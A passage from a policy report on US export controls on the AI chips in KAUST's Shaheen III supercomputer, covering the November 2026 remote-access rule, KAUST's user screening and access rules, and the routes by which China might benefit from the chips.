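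KAUST's ties to China most likely lengthened a review that would have been slow anyway. This can't be tested fairly, because no Saudi university without such ties ordered a similar machine at the same time. The ties may have influenced the licence's terms more than its date, since officials who feared misuse by particular users could limit those users' access without refusing the sale.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

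KAUST had been running its GPU partition for some months when BIS narrowed its 2009 position on remote computing. BIS had reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to bring protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

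The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across one data centre or several that share workloads. That is about 760 H100s, or 27% of KAUST's GPU partition. At 40% of their rated speed, that many H100s could do the calculations needed to train GPT-3 in about twelve days.

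BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press). The requirement followed suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Saudi Arabia is not one of the five countries, but an order like KAUST's still needs a licence, because the same rule formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule and restored the 2023 licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

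The remote-access requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including Saudi Arabia. It also covers chips that have already been delivered. If an owner starts using them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, that change of use can require a licence, even if the owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier remote access, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

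KAUST is unlikely to cross the threshold through its ordinary work. The rule concerns companies with headquarters in China, so a Chinese doctoral student enrolled at a Saudi university would not count. The outside research leaders on Shaheen came from 19 Saudi universities and 10 Saudi companies and agencies, according to KAUST's October 2025 slides. It is less clear whether the rule covers joint projects with Chinese institutions, because Morrison Foerster describe the restricted customers as companies, while Wiley use the broader word "entity", which could include a university or a research institute in Shenzhen.

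This ambiguity matters less because the threshold is high. The 24 A100s used for AceGPT's continued training had a combined TPP of about 120,000, or 1% of the threshold. Exceeding it on Shaheen III would take twelve users, each running the normal maximum of 64 GPUs at the same time on behalf of Chinese organisations. BIS wrote the rule with commercial data centres in mind, but the conditions of KAUST's own licence can restrict far smaller amounts of computing.

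Saudi Arabia has continued to do business with both the United States and China, and in September 2026 it announced new technology deals with China. Saudi suppliers will now need US permission to rent computing power in the kingdom to Chinese companies on a large scale.

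## Who may use KAUST's AI chips, and how China could still benefit

Neither BIS nor KAUST has published the conditions of the GPU licence. The university's own rules are the best substitute, but they cover its older machines in much more detail than the GPU partition.

### The terms of use

KAUST has had terms of use for its supercomputers since 2009, according to the revision history in the March 2024 version (KAUST, 2024). It updated them for Shaheen III on 25 September 2022, the day before HPE announced the machine, and added a check on organisations that November. The US chip restrictions of October 2022 might explain that check. Press coverage can't, because the first Financial Times article appeared nine months later.

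The March 2024 terms limited all the laboratory's machines to teaching and a list of research fields such as desalination, crops and geosciences. The list did not include AI, although Ibex was the university's main machine for it. That October the university issued new rules, KAUST's *Supercomputing Core Laboratory High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions* (2024). These gave the CPU partition a longer list of permitted fields, including data science, and opened Ibex to any research that university policy and export controls allowed.

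Both versions ban intelligence work, national security work and weapons development. The October text added the word "military". It also let KAUST refuse anyone it finds to be supporting military or intelligence work, which is useful because a person can be a concern without appearing on any US list.

Both versions let KAUST's own authorised students and faculty use the machines, and the October text adds staff, which presumably includes postdocs. Neither version separates these people by nationality. For outsiders, KAUST uses "computer tiers", which are country groups from the US export rules on computers and are unrelated to the tiers of the AI diffusion rule. In March it allowed organisations and nationals from Tiers 1, 2 and 3 but did not list the countries. In October it allowed those from Tiers 1 and 3 and listed China in Tier 3.

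China is on that list as part of Tier 3, which also contains Russia, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia itself. KAUST could not have excluded the whole tier without shutting out other Saudi institutions. A Chinese organisation is eligible in principle, but it must pass the screening and keep to the permitted uses, and the conditions of an export licence can still exclude it.

KAUST screens users and organisations against the Consolidated Screening List and refuses those on it. The one exception is for organisations that appear only on the Unverified List, which BIS uses for foreign parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm. A university committee can admit these case by case after the general counsel approves.

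Outsiders face more paperwork than KAUST's own researchers. Their organisation must first get approval, and they must send a copy of their passport, according to KAUST's *Apply for Access*. In its January 2025 form for these organisations, KAUST (2025) said it was "required to strictly control access" but did not say by whom.

KAUST also collects information about its own projects. KAUST's *Production Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU* requires the citizenship of every investigator, user and outside collaborator, while its *Ibex Proposal* (2025) requires it only for investigators. Applicants on both forms must disclose any defence research, any export-controlled documents they have accepted, and any agreement that restricts publication or excludes people by nationality. Those restrictions matter because US rules exempt much open research from control, and a project can lose the exemption by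 accepting them. KAUST depends on applicants to answer honestly, which is a weakness of this process.

### The GPU partition

The October 2024 procedures do not cover the GPU partition. Its users have separate accounts, with names that begin with "s-", and log in with two-factor authentication. They must first connect to a private network if they are off campus. They then reach the GPUs through a virtual desktop, which runs on KAUST's servers and appears in the user's browser. Their working files are stored on 20 petabytes of encrypted storage, according to KAUST.

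KAUST also tells users that it restricts GPU access while they travel in D:5 countries. This rule depends on the user's location, so it affects a Saudi professor visiting Beijing but not a Chinese student on campus.

KAUST refers users to a GPU access policy for the details, but that policy does not appear to be public. No public KAUST document appears to settle whether Chinese nationals on campus may use the GPUs. They would be eligible under the rules for the older machines, and KAUST said in November 2025 that the partition would serve faculty across the university. But the GPU licence may well be stricter. KAUST already records users' citizenship for other machines, so it could enforce a nationality rule if BIS demanded one. Such a rule would hurt KAUST, since by its own 2023 figures a third of its postdocs came from mainland China.

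### Orix, purchases and compliance staff

In 2026 KAUST also offered its researchers Orix, a cluster of 64 H100s and 64 H200s that it apparently rents from a cloud provider. KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix*, a form from June 2026, describes the arrangement as temporary and doesn't name the provider or the location. Users must be full-time KAUST staff, students or postdocs. KAUST must approve each one by name, and it logs what they do.

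Orix has the strictest published rule on partnerships. Nobody may use it for a project with external collaborators, "whether formal or informal", so a project like AceGPT would be ineligible. A doctoral student in the joint programme with CUHK-Shenzhen would also have difficulty getting access, because the student's second adviser works outside KAUST. Yet applicants do not have to give their citizenship on the form.

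| System | KAUST's own users | Outside users | Citizenship on the project form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU partition | Authorised faculty, students and staff | Approved organisations, after screening | Yes, for everyone named |
| Ibex GPUs | Authorised faculty, students and staff | Committee approval and screening | Yes, for investigators |
| GPU partition | Account holders, under an unpublished policy | No published rule | No public form |
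| Orix | Full-time members, approved by name | None | No |

A laboratory could try to avoid these rules by buying its own GPUs. But under KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure*, requests for high-performance GPUs, including single cards for a workstation, must go to export compliance and procurement staff before anyone places an order.

KAUST has recruited for three export compliance posts. KAUST's *Export Control Compliance Officer* advertises a post overseeing the whole compliance programme, including visiting researchers, foreign travel and "improper foreign influence". KAUST also sought an export compliance manager to screen Shaheen III's users against government lists and the licence conditions, review their research proposals and investigate possible violations. The manager is to work with the admissions and educational partnerships offices, which suggests that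 KAUST considers export risk when it recruits students and signs agreements. The third post, described in KAUST's *Export Compliance Coordinator* (2026), involves keeping the screening and clearance records.

Job advertisements show what a university wants done, but it is harder to know how well anyone does it. Even so, these are specialised posts for a university with fewer than 2,000 students. The coordinator post was still open to applicants in April 2026, six months after KAUST took over the GPUs.

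China could benefit from KAUST's chips in four ways: someone could move the chips to China, people there could use them remotely, people with ties to Chinese institutions could use them on campus, or researchers could take home what they learned or made.

### Moving the chips

A chip moved to China would be more useful to its new owner than time on a chip in Saudi Arabia, because KAUST could no longer log its use or cut off access. US re-export rules forbid sending the chips to China without permission. KAUST told the Financial Times that only its system administrator and HPE's teams had physical access to Shaheen III.

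The machine's construction also makes theft harder. The superchips sit eight to a blade in liquid-cooled cabinets, so a thief would probably have to remove a whole blade, and eight GPUs would disappear from the system at once. A workstation card is much easier to carry away. The superchips may also be vulnerable when KAUST retires the machine and has to dispose of all 2,800 of them.

Smugglers seem to have easier sources than a university supercomputer. In October 2026 US authorities arrested a California man accused of using false documents to smuggle $300 million worth of servers to China, according to AFP's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of $300m worth of computer servers* (2026). That is two and a half times the Financial Times's $120 million valuation of KAUST's chips.

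Neither the Financial Times nor the New York Times reported that any chip had left KAUST for China. But both published before the GPU partition arrived, so the lack of such reports is evidence only about the older hardware.

### Logging in from China

A Chinese institution could use remote access to get computing time without smuggling any chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the suspicions about Megaspeed concern this kind of access on a commercial scale. Normal KAUST projects fall far below the threshold of the November 2026 rule, so the university's licence and its own controls matter more than the rule does.

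KAUST forbids users to lend their accounts, and the second login check makes lending inconvenient. The private network should also give KAUST some idea of where a user is connecting from, although a determined user could hide this by connecting through a computer in another country. The October 2024 procedures contain no travel restriction for Ibex, whose A100s are older but still subject to US limits on sales to China.

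A larger gap is that logins show who is using the machine but little about who benefits. A researcher at KAUST could run a program for a colleague in Shenzhen and email the results, and every login would come from an authorised person on campus. To notice this, KAUST would need to understand the project. Its committee reviews proposals for large projects on the CPU partition every month, and it could start with the question about outside collaborators.

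There is little evidence of remote use from China. When KAUST counted Shaheen's outside project leaders in October 2025, all of them came from Saudi institutions. This count predates the opening of the GPU partition and excludes foreign partners in projects led by KAUST's own professors. AceGPT is the obvious example of such a partnership, but the location of the A100s that trained it is unknown.

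### Using the chips on campus

A researcher with ties to a Chinese institution could use KAUST's GPUs for work the institution wanted, or become better at work it would later pay for. This was the main fear the New York Times reported in 2024, and it is the hardest to address with hardware rules, because the chips stay in place and their user is authorised.

The screening identifies people and organisations on US lists, but it is less useful for identifying someone who left a listed university years ago or who belongs to an unlisted laboratory that works with a listed one. KAUST can ask about such ties and refuse access on its own judgement, and the unpublished licence conditions may require it to do so.

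A different difficulty with the ban on military work is that the same program can have civilian and military uses. KAUST plans to use the GPUs to monitor wildlife automatically from remote-sensing data, and similar methods can find vehicles. Its researchers already use the CPUs to simulate airflow around racing cars, and missile designers solve related equations. A reviewer can judge an applicant's stated purpose, but someone could later reuse the method for another.

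There is good evidence that people with Chinese ties have worked with KAUST's computers, but not that they misused them. In October 2025, when only the CPU partition of Shaheen III was open, KAUST listed Jinchao Xu, the mathematician behind AceGPT, among the professors leading projects on the machine. He therefore had access despite his partnership with Shenzhen, but the listing isn't evidence that anyone in Shenzhen used the machine.

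A staff member told Kerr and colleagues that Chinese universities supplied interns for testing GPUs, but this conversation took place two years before KAUST received the GPU partition. If the account is right, the interns must have tested other hardware, perhaps Ibex. The New York Times found people from the "Seven Sons" but did not report any misuse by them.

### How much computing a user could get

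The value of any misuse depends heavily on how much computing time it involves. A user running the normal maximum of 64 GPUs for a day gets 1,536 GPU-hours, while all 2,800 GPUs running for thirty days would provide about two million.

Those numbers can be compared with the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the model's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The figure excludes earlier research and test runs.

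| Computers | Time to supply 2.788 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 64 GPUs, the normal limit for one KAUST user | About 5 years |
| The whole GPU partition | About 6 weeks |
| 100,000 H100s, as at xAI's site in 2024 | About 28 hours |

These times are based on each GPU doing the same work per hour as one of DeepSeek's. Nobody could secretly train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on Shaheen III, because it would take the entire partition for six weeks and hundreds of other researchers would notice that their jobs were not starting. DeepSeek-V3 is also two years old, and DeepSeek trained it without KAUST's help.

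An ordinary account is enough for smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model to a new language or a specialised task. At 40% of their rated speed, 64 GPUs could repeat all of AceGPT's continued training in just under a day. The default queue stops each job after 24 hours, but a user can save the model's progress and resume in another job. Some military tasks may need only this kind of adaptation. The benefit to China would probably still be modest, because a Chinese laboratory can find 64 suitable GPUs at home much more easily than 2,800.

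A researcher who persuades KAUST to grant a larger share of its GPUs is probably a greater concern than one who stays within the limit. They could do work that is difficult to arrange at a Chinese university, but would have to justify the request and show that their program runs well on more GPUs. That at least gives staff a reason to look closely at the largest users.

### Taking skills, code and models home

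Researchers who return to China take their experience with them, and possibly code and trained models. This is the best documented of the four routes, since Al-Sudairi and colleagues found that many of KAUST's Chinese alumni had taken jobs in mainland China. Graduates of any international university do the same when they return home.

US technology rules generally don't restrict ordinary machine-learning skills. KAUST may be able to make files harder to copy, but that wouldn't affect what people remember. In November 2025 it advertised for an engineer to manage virtual desktops, record the sessions of users with special privileges and carry out "export boundary enforcement", according to KAUST's *Senior Secure Platform Specialist* (2025). The advertisement doesn't name Shaheen III, but the engineer would work with the supercomputing teams, and the GPU partition uses a virtual desktop.

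Defenders of open research can reply that most of this would reach China anyway. KAUST's scientists publish papers that anyone in Shenzhen can read, and KAUST treats plans to publish as normal in its application forms. The AceGPT team released its models for download. DeepSeek likewise published V3's weights, so a student at KAUST can use them without asking anyone in China. If the results are public, it makes little difference to China whether the person who produced them was Chinese.

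This reply is convincing for published work. The chip controls limit how much computing China can get and were not designed to stop publication. The reply is weaker for what researchers do not publish, such as failed experiments, private models and the practical skill of keeping a program running across hundreds of GPUs. People mostly learn that skill by doing it, and few universities have a machine that makes this possible.

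DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs with engineers it already had, so a few dozen graduates returning from KAUST would probably add little to China's AI industry as a whole. They could make much more difference to a single military laboratory where nobody had experience training models on large GPU clusters.
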